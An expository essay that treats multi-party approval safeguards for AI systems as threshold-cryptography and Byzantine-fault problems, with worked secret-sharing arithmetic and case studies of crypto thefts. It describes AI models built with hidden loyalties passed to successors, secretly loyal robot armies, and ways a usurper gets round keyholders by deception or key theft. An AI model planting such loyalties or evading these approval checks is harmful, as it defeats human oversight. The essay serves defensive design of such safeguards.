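# Byzantine fault tolerance and threshold cryptography as models of corruptible keyholders

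## Why threshold models are applied to people who guard AI systems

Byzantine fault tolerance is the study of how to keep a group of machines in agreement when some of them malfunction or send false information. Threshold cryptography splits a secret key among several holders so that a fixed number of them must cooperate to use it. Proofs in both fields show that a system stays safe as long as no more than a stated number of its participants are working for an adversary.

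Researchers who worry that someone will use AI to take power have proposed similar safeguards, in which several people must approve before anyone can use or alter a powerful system. If the comparison holds, we can use the theory to measure such a safeguard by counting the people a usurper would have to win over. A usurper here is anyone trying to gain or keep power illegitimately, which may include the head of the organisation that runs the safeguard.

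### The help that usurpers have needed

Armies, ministries and economies consist of people, who can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write that even dictators rely on others to stay in power, and that this reliance spreads power through society. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives a more recent example from 2024, when various South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and their refusal probably prevented something worse.

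Davidson and his co-authors are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, cyber attack and strategic planning. A leader with enough of it could do without the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation used to be necessary. A military might train its robots to obey the head of state because he is commander-in-chief, without specifying what they should do if his orders are illegal. An executive whose staff are already AI systems could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and an army would eventually buy one. Or a few officials and executives could keep the strongest systems to themselves and out-plan everybody else. At the extreme, one person could carry out a coup with no human help. Davidson later told the AI risk podcast AXRP, in *Tom Davidson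 on AI-enabled Coups*, that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, a figure he called "very made up".

In the same interview, Davidson explains why even a conventional coup needs fewer active supporters than one might expect. Following the political scientist Naunihal Singh, he describes a military coup as an attempt to convince each soldier that the others have already joined it. A plotter with a tenth of the army can succeed if the rest don't know how their colleagues feel and nobody wants to be the first to object, because soldiers who do nothing help the plotter even if they privately oppose the coup. Davidson thinks the same would hold for an automated army in which 10% of the machines were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing by default during a crisis.

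*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to guide the training of its AI model Claude, notes that illegitimate power grabs have depended on soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens going along, and that advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. It therefore asks Claude to regard itself as "one (perhaps many) of the 'many hands'" that such grabs have required. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The most flagrant cases fall under a separate list of things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions.

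How much protection this gives is uncertain. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the document, grants that the model's outputs may not always live up to it. The constitution also applies to Anthropic's general-access models and does not fully fit some of its specialised ones. The words "perhaps many" pose a larger problem for anyone trying to count. Soldiers can each respond differently to an unlawful order, but copies of one model have all had the same training, and whoever alters the model alters every copy. The model's refusal is therefore only as dependable as the controls on who may retrain it or run a version without its guardrails, and those controls depend on people.

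### Proposals that require several people

AI developers keep some versions of their models with few safety guardrails for use by staff. Forethought suggests requiring permission from several parties to access these models, allowing access only through an interface that logs and monitors what users do, or not training such models at all. It says security has to hold against "even the most senior insiders", since a chief executive may already have the necessary permissions or be able to demand them.

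The proposal for military AI is that no individual should control enough of it to stage a coup. Orders could pass through many officers, each in charge of a small group of machines. Alternatively, a large force could act as one body but follow orders only after several high-ranking officials had approved them. Larger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto them. Davidson and his co-authors apply the same idea to AI research. A model could refuse work that might be used to plant a hidden loyalty until several people had approved it, and projects that use a lot of computing power could need more approvals. In a later article, Forethought also calls for multi-party authorisation of autonomous weapons and limits on how much autonomous force one person can command.

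The three authors acknowledge an obvious objection, that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. They answer that some protections are beyond any one person's control, since a government cannot by itself rewrite the terms on which it buys AI from a company. They add that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they saw a clear chance, which is plausible but hard to test. The objection matters a great deal to anyone designing a safeguard, because an approval rule that the chief executive can repeal alone has, in effect, one approver. American policy on autonomous weapons has a similar weakness, since it rests on a Defense Department directive that, as Forethought points out, the government could rescind at any time.

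The proposals also leave the number of approvers open. Davidson and his co-authors write of "several people" and "multiple high-ranking officials", which is reasonable in a survey of policy ideas, but a designer has to choose a number and defend it. Five approvers may be no safer than three if all five owe their jobs to the usurper.

### Agreement among liars, and keys that nobody holds alone

Computer scientists met this type of problem when they tried to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan. Some of them are traitors, who may tell one general to attack and another to retreat. The loyal generals need a procedure that brings them to the same decision whatever the traitors send. With oral messages alone, such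 a procedure exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

The story stands for computers that send conflicting information to different parts of a system. A failure in which a participant may do anything, including telling different lies to different people, has since been known as a Byzantine fault. For example, a member of an approval committee might tell the security team that the board has consented, and tell the board that nobody has asked for anything.

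Threshold cryptography addresses a different problem, which is that anyone who holds a key can use it. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) imagines a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key is convenient but easy to abuse, while requiring every executive to take part in each signature is safe but inconvenient. The usual compromise is to require three signatures. To enforce this, Shamir proposes giving each executive a card that holds one piece of the key. The signing machine accepts any three cards, temporarily rebuilds the key, and then destroys it. The algebra behind the scheme ensures that someone with only two pieces learns nothing about the key.

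In later designs, the key need not be reassembled even for that moment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), defines a threshold scheme as one in which the parties jointly carry out an operation such as signing or decrypting while the secret key stays split among them. NIST is still developing this area, and *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) sets out the agency's request for reference material.

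NIST's cryptographers consider human failings as well as technical ones. In *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bank employee who signs off high-value transactions and goes rogue, and they recommend threshold schemes partly to spread the trust that institutions place in their operators. They also warn that splitting a key does not by itself make a system safer than an ordinary one. More components and more channels between them give an attacker more targets, and the number of compromised parts a system can tolerate before it leaks a secret may differ from the number it can tolerate before it produces false results.

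Both families of models depend on a fault bound, usually written *f*, which is the largest number of corrupted participants for which the guarantee holds. A participant is corrupted if their key or behaviour serves the adversary, for whatever reason. The theorems show that the system is safe if at most *f* participants are corrupted, but the designer has to assume that this condition holds. For example, a proof that a safeguard survives two corrupted members does not show whether a third would take a bribe.

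### Acting and blocking

A keyholder is a person, or a machine that a person controls, whose approval or share of a key counts towards permitting an action. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, any *k* of the *n* keyholders can act, and fewer than *k* cannot. The number needed to block an action is *n* − *k* + 1, because if that many keyholders refuse or are absent, only *k* − 1 remain.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three keyholders can act, and any three can block an action by refusing, because that leaves only two. Two corrupted keyholders can do neither, and the organisation can still function when two keyholders are ill or on holiday. Under a 5-of-5 rule, all five must agree to act, so any one of them can block.

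With five keyholders, the number needed to take an action and the number needed to block it always add up to six, so each extra keyholder required to act makes the action easier to block by one keyholder. Shamir noted that requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto, which can paralyse the group. He suggested choosing *k* and *n* so that a large enough majority can take an action and a large enough minority can block it.

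Which of the two numbers protects against a usurper depends on what the keyholders are guarding. If the action is removing a model's guardrails, the usurper wants it to happen, and 5 of 5 is the strictest rule. Forethought also proposes that autonomous weapons should have a remote off-switch under human control. If using that switch requires 5 of 5, a usurper who wants the weapons to keep running needs only one keyholder to be unavailable.

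An approval rule can also make inaction work against a usurper. In the coups that Davidson describes, soldiers who wait to see what happens let the plotter win. When an action needs three approvals, a keyholder who waits has withheld one. This is a considerable advantage over relying on people to resist, but it applies only to actions the usurper needs to take. Hesitating to use the off-switch still helps the usurper.

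### From keys to recruits

A corrupt keyholder must recruit one fewer person than the number of keys needed to act, where a recruit is someone who knowingly agrees to help. In Shamir's example, an unfaithful executive who wants to forge a signature under the three-signature rule needs "at least two accomplices", because the executive already has one of the cards.

The number of people an attacker must corrupt can be smaller than the number of key pieces required. In one arrangement that Shamir describes, a signature requires three pieces, and the company's president receives three, each vice-president two and every other executive one. The president can therefore sign alone. A keyholder can also count as corrupted without knowingly helping the attacker. Someone may have stolen the keyholder's card or lied about what the signature was for, and both cases are mathematically the same as a bribe.

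The threshold *k* can also be lower than the number of people a usurper must win over. Approving a change to an AI system is different from making it, and engineers who hold no key may still have to do the work and keep quiet about it. A defender wants to know the number of recruits needed, meaning the fewest people a usurper must knowingly bring in, and *k* is only a first guess at that number.

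## Deciding what counts as a corrupted keyholder

A keyholder who is away, one who leaks secrets and one who has taken a bribe do different kinds of damage to a committee. A safeguard that works when two keyholders are away may fail when two have been bribed. Computer scientists therefore specify what a corrupted participant can do before they prove how many a system can tolerate.

### Silence, leaks and lies

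The mildest failure is to stop responding, as when a machine crashes or a keyholder falls ill. A silent keyholder can help block an action but can't help anyone take one unless the rules treat silence as consent. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a missing message means. In Lamport and colleagues' algorithm for the Byzantine generals, a lieutenant who hears nothing from the commander assumes the order is to retreat. A committee that approves requests unless someone objects by Friday treats silence as consent, and a usurper could exploit that rule by making a request while members are away on holiday.

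A semi-honest (or honest-but-curious) participant follows every rule but tries to learn more than it should. *MPC with Friends and Foes*, by Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky, studies this behaviour in multiparty computation, where several parties work out a result together without showing one another their data. The adversary in this model can pool everything its semi-honest parties hold or see, but cannot make them break the rules.

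On a committee, the equivalent is a member who votes conscientiously and then tells the usurper everything. The harm depends on what the member can leak. A usurper who learns how three members voted gains no approvals. But if each member holds a share of a key and any three shares rebuild it, three leaking members give the usurper the key, even though none of them has approved anything improper and the committee's records would look normal.

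Byzantine participants, whom cryptographers call malicious, can behave arbitrarily, including by staying silent, leaking, or following the rules until a critical moment. A guarantee against two Byzantine participants therefore generally covers two silent or leaking ones as well, but the reverse does not hold. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed that a processor sending inconsistent information to the other two can defeat any traditional three-processor design, which engineers had assumed could tolerate one faulty member.

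Cryptographers also study covert adversaries, who will cheat in any way they can but want to avoid being caught. This model probably best describes most dishonest employees, who could lose their careers and go to prison. For an AI safeguard, it is still wiser to assume Byzantine behaviour, because a keyholder who expects to take control of the country soon has less reason than an embezzler to worry about detection.

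### One adversary in charge of everyone

Alon and colleagues explain that classical definitions of security assume "a single adversarial entity" that controls all the corrupted parties. This adversary sees whatever any of them sees and decides what each will do. The definitions therefore leave out corrupted parties who panic, misunderstand the plan or ask for more money.

Human plotters have to find and trust each other, whereas the formal model assumes that one adversary directs every corrupted keyholder. Suppose an action needs two of five keyholders, and two of them have each taken money from a different outsider. Under the model, the safeguard has already failed. In practice, the two may never learn about each other. Even if they do, they have to agree on a plan, and each has to trust the other not to confess. Davidson's coup plotter, who must convince soldiers that their colleagues have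 already joined, has the same problem on a larger scale.

The models are cautious in assuming that corrupted keyholders coordinate perfectly. A safeguard that withstands two perfectly coordinated traitors will also withstand two who can barely coordinate. The threshold *k* doesn't reflect how hard it is to assemble a conspiracy, so it may understate the difficulty of the usurper's task.

Canetti and Vald (2012), in *Universally Composable Security With Local Adversaries*, note that assuming a single central adversary is adequate for showing that inputs stay secret and outputs correct under a coordinated attack, but not for properties that depend on restricting what separate adversaries can tell one another. For example, an organisation might hide its keyholders' identities from each other so that a corrupt one would not know whom to approach. This could well help, but a theorem that assumes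 the corrupted parties are already in contact cannot show that it does, so the designer would have to argue for it separately.

The models make a less cautious assumption about honest participants, that they do only what the protocol prescribes. Alon and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this. Suppose any three of five shares rebuild a secret and the adversary has two, which reveal nothing on their own. If the adversary sends both to an honest keyholder, that person now has three and can rebuild the secret alone. Under the classical definition this is not a breach, since the adversary still does not know the secret. An organisation that wanted three people to be involved would surely consider it one, because a single keyholder, who agreed to nothing, now has the power of three and the adversary may win that person over later.

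Telling honest parties to delete anything they should not have received is not a reliable remedy. They may be unable to erase it, and the adversary can hide the extra information inside messages that the protocol requires. Alon and colleagues instead propose a stricter definition, which protects secrets from *t* malicious parties and also from any group of up to *h* honest parties who look at whatever reaches them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove that *m* parties can compute any function with this protection, and with every honest party certain to receive the result, if and only if

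2*t* + *h* < *m*.

Each malicious party counts as two and each curious party as one, and the total must be less than the number of parties. With five parties, one malicious party and two curious ones are therefore tolerable (2 + 2 = 4), but two malicious parties and one curious one are too many (4 + 1 = 5).

Counting every curious party as malicious, though it might seem simpler, can be too strict. In a group of five, one malicious and two curious parties would count as three malicious ones, which the formula rules out. The shortcut can also miss leaks. Alon and colleagues show that some protocols are secure against *t* + 1 malicious parties and yet allow *t* malicious parties to leak information to an honest one.

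These theorems are about joint computation, so the formula does not apply to a committee that only votes. It still gives designers a reason to ask what honest keyholders would do if they received a colleague's password or a copied key share by email.

### Corruptions and recruits

The main difficulty in applying the models to people is that a bribe and a stolen card count equally as corruptions, although only the bribe recruits the keyholder. The table lists six ways to obtain a keyholder's approval or key share, each of which supplies one of the *k* approvals the usurper needs to reach the threshold.

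| What the usurper does | Uses up one unit of the threshold? | Needs a willing conspirator? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the keyholder to help | Yes | Yes |
| Persuades the keyholder to support the plot | Yes | Yes |
| Orders the keyholder to approve | Yes | Only if the keyholder knows the order's real purpose |
| Threatens the keyholder | Yes | No, although the keyholder knows that something is wrong |
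| Deceives the keyholder about what the approval will do | Yes | No |
| Steals the keyholder's key or share | Yes | No |

If *d* of the *k* approvals come from people who did not knowingly agree to help, the usurper needs only *k* − *d* recruits among the keyholders. Suppose a chief executive under a 3-of-5 rule can get one keyholder's approval by giving an order and another's by deception. The executive then needs only one recruit, or none if the executive is also a keyholder.

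Keyholders who act under threats or orders are hard to classify. A threatened keyholder has not joined the plot in any ordinary sense, but knows about it and could report it, so threats are riskier for the usurper than deception. Orders are even harder to classify, because an official may suspect that an instruction is improper and decide not to ask. Counting this official as a recruit would overstate the number of people the usurper had to win over. A defender should therefore assume that such an official would approve without having to join the plot, and accept the lower count.

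Both corruptions and recruits are worth counting. The number of corruptions determines whether the theorem's guarantee still applies. Recruits are the people who would have to decide to take part, and so could refuse on grounds of conscience. A keyholder deceived by the usurper may be entirely loyal and still approve, because they see nothing to object to.

### The Drift theft

On 1 April 2026, an attacker took about $285 million from Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency trading platform on the Solana blockchain. According to *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis by the blockchain security company BlockSec, any two members of the platform's five-person Security Council could change its most powerful settings with immediate effect. The attacker led two members to approve transactions they misunderstood, used the approvals to take administrative control, and made 31 withdrawals in about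 12 minutes. In its later recovery plan, Drift (2026) put the loss at $295 million and reported that the forensic firm Mandiant had confirmed a link to North Korea.

The action needed two approvals, so the council's guarantee held against one corrupted member, but the attacker corrupted two. As far as anyone has reported, the attacker had not recruited either of them. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes both as having signed "unwittingly". The approval rule worked as intended, because it required two valid approvals and received them.

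It is less clear whether these keyholders count as cases of deception or theft. BlockSec concludes that nobody had compromised their keys. But Drift (2026), in an earlier update it called preliminary, said the attackers might have compromised its contributors' devices. If an intruder's software produced an approval without the owner's involvement, theft would be the better word. Either way, the attackers obtained two approvals toward the threshold without needing a willing conspirator. Neither account mentions a willing insider, although the investigation was still under way when both appeared.

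The attackers had no recruits on the council, but they still needed people. According to Drift, the operation took about six months and needed an organisation behind it, and some of those involved met Drift's contributors in person. A state already has people for this work, but a usurper inside an AI company might have to find them. Anyone who knowingly helped to deceive the keyholders would be a recruit, even without a key.

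By deceiving keyholders, a usurper can therefore recruit helpers outside the committee instead of members of it. This still benefits the usurper, who can choose helpers and avoid anybody who seems likely to refuse, whereas the keyholders were chosen by the organisation, perhaps for their independence.

BlockSec and Crowell & Moring both recommend requiring more approvals, and the law firm gives 3 of 5 and 4 of 7 as examples. A third approval would have forced the attacker to mislead another person, who might have noticed the problem. But according to BlockSec's timeline, Drift changed the council's membership on 27 March, which invalidated the approvals the attacker had already collected, and by 30 March the attacker had apparently obtained two more. Someone who can do that in three days may be able to get a third, especially if all the members see the same misleading request.

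### Valid signatures without consent

In February 2025, before the Drift case, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost nearly $1.5 billion in a theft that Garcia (2026), in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, attributes to North Korea. BlockSec uses Bybit as an example of how an unauthorised operation can obtain a valid signature without the attacker stealing the private key. On that description, Bybit resembles Drift, and protecting the keys more carefully would not have been enough. Garcia called it the largest crypto theft in history, but Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, reports that the FBI holds North Korea responsible for taking over $6 billion from the exchange Binance on about 29 October 2026.

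In a more recent theft, the threshold failed because the attacker stole the shares themselves. Chainflip is a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, and its many operators' computers each hold a share of the keys to its vaults. It lost about $12.6 million on 21 November 2026. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, a blog article based largely on the project's own report, explains that the attacker extracted enough shares from these computers to sign transactions outside the network. The investigation has not confirmed every step, but on this account no operator approved the transfers, even by mistake.

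Splitting a key among many holders is supposed to make it harder to steal, since a thief has to break into several places. But if all the holders run the same software, one flaw in it may expose them all. If security is measured by how many holders an attacker must recruit, such a system could score zero, however high its threshold.

### Seeing what one approves

A threshold protects an action only if each keyholder can see and understand what they are approving. BlockSec argues that the whole approval process must be trustworthy, from drafting a request to how the signer sees and interprets it. Crowell & Moring advise giving approvers complete, independently verified information. A research paper from Japan's financial regulator, the JFSA (2026), likewise calls for security controls at crypto exchanges that go beyond managing signing keys.

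Clear requests help the defender by bringing the number of people a usurper must recruit closer to *k*. A usurper who cannot mislead the keyholders has to pay, persuade, threaten or openly order them, or steal their keys. In every case except theft, the keyholder knows what the approval will do and can refuse or warn someone.

Suppose a company requires three approvals to change the guardrails on its most capable model. A request headed "update deployment settings" might switch off the monitoring of a senior executive's account. The keyholders need a plain statement of what will change and who asked for it, from a source that the requester does not control. The system must then make exactly that change. If it can substitute another one after they approve, their approval could authorise any change.

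The approvals at Drift did not expire, so the attacker could collect them early and choose when to use them. BlockSec recommends approvals that expire or that the signer can revoke, and a delay before any powerful action takes effect. Crowell & Moring suggest a delay of 24, 48 or 72 hours. Drift has since announced alerts, delays for sensitive operations, and a separate approval device for each signer.

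A delay is also one of the few measures that help against theft, because it gives keyholders time to notice an approval they never gave, but only if somebody is watching. At Chainflip, an automated monitor posted a warning about the first vault at 06:49, but the team was still evaluating the monitor and had not connected it to the staff alert system. The attacker emptied a second vault at about 07:11, and nobody raised the alarm until 07:41.

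The keyholders of an AI system will often find it harder to understand a request than those of a crypto exchange. A careful signer can check a payment's amount and destination, but a training run has no equivalent details to check. Its description may be completely accurate and still not reveal that the resulting model will have a hidden loyalty of the kind Davidson and his co-authors fear. The keyholders would have to rely on specialists who had examined the data and tested the model. If all five keyholders read the same specialist's summary, that specialist can mislead the whole committee.

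## Splitting a key so that several holders must cooperate

Even keyholders who understand every request protect nothing if somebody else can act without them. If an organisation keeps its key in one place and forbids anyone to use it until three people agree, whoever looks after the key can ignore the rule. Secret sharing prevents this because nobody has a usable key until enough holders combine their shares.

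### From padlocks to curves

Shamir introduces the problem with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. If they use padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. Two different groups of five cannot lack the key to the same lock, because together they include at least six scientists, who must be able to open every lock. There are 462 ways to choose five scientists from eleven, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

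A 3-of-5 rule would take only ten locks and six keys per holder, but the numbers grow exponentially with the size of the group. Shamir replaced the locks with school algebra. Exactly one straight line passes through two points, and exactly one curve of the form *a* + *bx* + *cx*² passes through three points with different values of *x*. In general, *k* such points determine a polynomial whose highest power is at most *k* − 1. To require three holders to recover a secret, Shamir hides it in a curve of the form *a* + *bx* + *cx*² and gives each holder one point on the curve.

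George Blakley also invented secret sharing in 1979, independently of Shamir, according to LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing*. His version uses planes instead of curves: the secret is a point in space, and each holder receives a plane that passes through it. Three suitably chosen planes meet only at that point, while two meet along a line, which leaves the point undetermined. Shamir called this scheme "somewhat less efficient", and the threshold systems described below build on his.

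### A 3-of-5 example

The arithmetic works modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. The prime must be larger than both the secret and the number of holders. Real systems use enormous primes, but 17 is enough to show the method.

1. Someone acting as the dealer chooses a secret, here 13.
2. The dealer picks two random numbers from 0 to 16, here 10 and 2, and uses them to form the curve *f*(*x*) = 13 + 10*x* + 2*x*².
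3. The dealer works out the value of the curve at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, gives one value to each holder, and destroys everything else.

| Holder | Value of the curve | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 + 10 + 2 = 25 | 8 |
| 2 | 13 + 20 + 8 = 41 | 7 |
| 3 | 13 + 30 + 18 = 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 13 + 40 + 32 = 85 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 + 50 + 50 = 113 | 11 |

The secret is the value of the curve at *x* = 0. Any three holders can find it by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on which holders take part, so they are not secret. Holder 1's weight, for example, is the product of *j*/(*j* − 1) over the other participants' numbers *j*. If the others are holders 2 and 3, this gives 2/1 × 3/2 = 3. The weights for holders 2 and 3 are −3 and 1, and the three of them compute

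3·8 − 3·7 + 10 = 13.

Holders 1, 4 and 5 would use the weights 13, 4 and 1 instead. Their total is 13·8 + 4·0 + 11 = 115, which also leaves a remainder of 13. Holder 4's share of 0 is as useful as any other.

### A plot that is one person short

Suppose holders 1 and 2 conspire. They know their own shares, 8 and 7, and the formula, so they can work out that the secret equals holder 3's share plus 3. But that share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret.

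| If the secret were | The curve would be | Holder 3's share would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4*x* + 4*x*² | 14 |
| 5 | 5 + 5*x* + 15*x*² | 2 |
| 9 | 9 + 16*x* | 6 |
| 13 | 13 + 10*x* + 2*x*² | 10 |

All four curves pass through the conspirators' two points, as does one curve for each of the other 13 possible secrets. Since the dealer chose the coefficients at random, all 17 curves are equally likely. The conspirators have a one in 17 chance of guessing the secret, the same as before they compared shares. With a key of realistic length, the chance is negligible.

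The proof depends on the dealer choosing the coefficients at random, with zero allowed. The curve for a secret of 9 is a straight line, because its *x*² coefficient is zero. If the dealer rejected zero because it didn't look random enough, the two conspirators could rule out 9.

Simply cutting a key into pieces protects it much less. If three people each hold four digits of a twelve-digit safe code, two of them together have only 10,000 combinations left to try. Under Shamir's scheme, two conspirators have as much work to do as a stranger. This guarantee holds even against unlimited computing power, which is unusual in cryptography, because their two shares contain no information about the key.

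A usurper who has won over two of the three necessary holders therefore has none of the key. In most conspiracies, by contrast, each recruit brings some new access or information. The two recruits are still dangerous, since they can keep their shares and look for a third holder. Their efforts are wasted only if the organisation refreshes the shares first.

### Using a key without assembling it

Shamir points out that the cheque-signing machine stores no secrets and so needs no protection against inspection. But it does need protection against tampering, because it holds the whole key while it signs a cheque. Once three executives had approved a single cheque, a technician who had altered the machine to save a copy of the key could sign anything without them.

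Threshold signatures and threshold decryption avoid this by never assembling the key. *Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software library for such schemes, describes the simplest kind as having three steps. Each holder uses a share of the key to produce a partial result. The software then checks the partial results and combines them into the signature or decrypted message.

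The example above can show how this works for decryption. In ElGamal encryption, which most electronic voting systems use, each encrypted message comes with a number *c*. To read the message, one needs *c* raised to the power of the secret key, which in this case is *c*¹³. Holder 1 raises *c* to the power of 8 and publishes the result. Holders 2 and 3 do the same with 7 and 10. Anyone can then apply the weights from before:

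(*c*⁸)³ × (*c*⁷)⁻³ × *c*¹⁰ = *c*²⁴⁻²¹⁺¹⁰ = *c*¹³.

The holders can now read this message, but none has seen the number 13, and they must cooperate again to read the next one. They published *c*⁸, *c*⁷ and *c*¹⁰ but not the shares themselves. With numbers of realistic size, no ordinary computer can feasibly work backwards from *c*⁸ to 8.

This last step relies on a problem being hard to solve, so its guarantee is weaker than that of secret sharing alone. A large quantum computer could solve the problem, which is why, as Brandão and Peralta note, NIST plans by 2035 to stop allowing its current quantum-vulnerable standards for signatures and public-key encryption. An organisation that expects a safeguard to last beyond 2035 needs a newer type of threshold scheme.

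Splitting a signing key protects an AI system differently from splitting a decryption key. A company can encrypt the file containing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that three holders must cooperate to open it. Once they have, someone can copy the decrypted file and use it without them. A signature applies to only one message, so if the company's servers accept a change to a model only when it carries a valid signature, the holders must take part in every change. Splitting the decryption key can help stop a thief who takes the stored file, but it gives the holders little control over an insider who works with the model after they have opened it.

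A threshold signature usually looks the same as one made with an undivided key, so software that checks ordinary signatures will accept it. This makes threshold schemes easy to add to existing systems. However, the signature may not show which three holders signed, so an organisation that wants to know has to record their identities separately.

### Who hands out the shares

The dealer knows the whole secret. If the dealer keeps a copy, the threshold protects against everyone except the dealer, and a usurper needs to recruit only the dealer, or nobody if the usurper was the dealer. A dishonest dealer can also sabotage the scheme by handing out a wrong share. If holder 2 receives a 9 instead of a 7, holders 1, 2 and 3 will compute 7 as the secret, while holders 1, 4 and 5 will compute 13. The holders may not discover the mismatch until an emergency.

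Verifiable secret sharing lets holders detect a bad share without revealing it. The dealer takes a publicly known number *g* and publishes *g*¹³, *g*¹⁰ and *g*², which correspond to the three coefficients of the curve. Holder 2 then checks whether

*g*⁷ = *g*¹³ × (*g*¹⁰)² × (*g*²)⁴.

The right-hand side is *g*⁴¹, which equals *g*⁷ because exponents are also reduced modulo 17. A share of 9 would fail the test. The group can also use the published numbers to catch a holder who lies when it rebuilds the secret. Without them, holder 3 could announce 11 instead of 10. The others would compute 14, while holder 3, knowing the size of the lie, could subtract 1 and alone have the true key.

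A dealer who passes verification can still keep a copy of the secret. Distributed key generation prevents this by making every holder a dealer. In the design that most election systems follow, each of the five participants chooses a random curve and sends every other participant one point on it. Each participant then adds the points they received to one from their own curve. The sum of five such curves is another curve of the same type, so these totals are shares of a key that equals the sum of the five secrets and that nobody has ever known. Barbaraci and colleagues consider this approach more secure but more complex than using a dealer.

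The complexity can conceal mistakes. In *REACTIVE*, a study of the people who hold keys in electronic elections, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira show that a published version of this design, which was supposed to work for any threshold, can fail badly. During set-up, each participant publishes a number based on their own secret, and the product of these numbers becomes the group's public key. A dishonest participant can wait until the others have published, choose a key pair in private, and then publish whatever number makes the product equal the public key of that pair. That participant then holds the group's entire secret key.

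The share checks can catch this because the cheat does not know the secret behind the number they have published, but the checks are reliable only if at least *k* honest participants make them. With fewer, the cheat can invent figures that pass. Benaloh and colleagues illustrate the attack with three trustees, all of whom must cooperate to decrypt. Two are corrupt, but only one has to break the protocol. By the same reasoning, one corrupt trustee would be enough, since the two honest ones are still fewer than three. An attacker who seemed to need three corrupt trustees would then need only one, provided that trustee took part when the group created its key.

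A simple remedy is for participants to commit to their numbers before anyone reveals them, or for each to prove that they know the secret behind the number they publish. Belenios, a voting system whose documentation cites the flawed proof, turned out to include an extra proof of this second type, and Benaloh and colleagues show that Belenios's method is secure with up to *k* − 1 corrupted trustees. People who rely on a threshold should ask how the organisation created the key as well as how many holders it takes to use it.

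### Where the standards stand

An organisation that wants an official standard for splitting keys this way will have to wait. NIST requested reference material in January 2026 to inform later recommendations, and it lists the project's earlier publications as reports, a roadmap, a bulletin and draft notes.

During 2026, teams of cryptographers submitted outlines of their planned schemes in three rounds. According to NIST, the rounds produced 26, 10 and 24 outlines, and the last round of talks ended on 13 October. Under the original timetable, complete proposals were due by 19 October and an initial report was expected in about 2027. NIST later said it would confirm the deadlines only after the third round, and its project page still listed no new dates in November.

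The proposals show how much a threshold can depend on the details of a scheme. NIST's *TCPT2* (2026), the programme of the July talks, includes TALUS, a signature scheme whose designers had to revise it after other researchers found a way to recover the key from an earlier version. The team presenting another scheme, FaFROST, warned that a single misbehaving signer can stall a group indefinitely if the others cannot tell who is responsible. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it should take three people to block an action, but this is true only if the honest holders can identify a saboteur and sign without that person, as FaFROST allows.

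Some designs are secure only if a majority of the holders are honest. Such a design is adequate for a 3-of-5 rule, which has to withstand two corrupted holders, but not for a 4-of-5 rule, which is chosen to withstand three. An organisation that raises *k* without changing the protocol may therefore gain less than it expects. At the July talks, a team from the key-management company Dfns argued that too little standardisation work had addressed honest-majority designs, which can be much faster when a fixed set of independent servers holds the shares. People guarding an AI system sign far less often than such servers, so they have less reason to give up security for speed.

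NIST also distinguishes between an adversary who decides in advance whom to corrupt and an adaptive one who decides while the protocol is running. It requires submissions to include a proof of security against corrupted participants who break the rules, but accepts a technical argument for security against adaptive corruption. The proof for Belenios covers only corruption decided in advance. A human usurper would surely be adaptive, approaching whichever holder seemed unhappy or short of money. Adaptive corruption does not weaken the secrecy of Shamir's shares, since any two reveal nothing however the usurper chose them, but it can matter for the more elaborate protocols built on them.

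### Weighing misuse against loss

Requiring more keyholders to cooperate makes a key harder to misuse but easier to lose. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the people who design such systems, could not decrypt the result of its election for officers. It had used Helios, an online voting system, and split the decryption key among three trustees. Its announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), explains that all three were required so that no two could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes. One trustee had irretrievably lost their part of the key, so after a month of voting the IACR had to hold the election again.

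The IACR called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". It decided to require only two of the three trustees in the new election (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). It also introduced a written procedure for looking after keys, and the trustee who had lost the key resigned, according to heise online's *WTF*.

| Rule | Number needed to act | Number needed to block | Lost keys it can survive |
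|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 (before) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 (after) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

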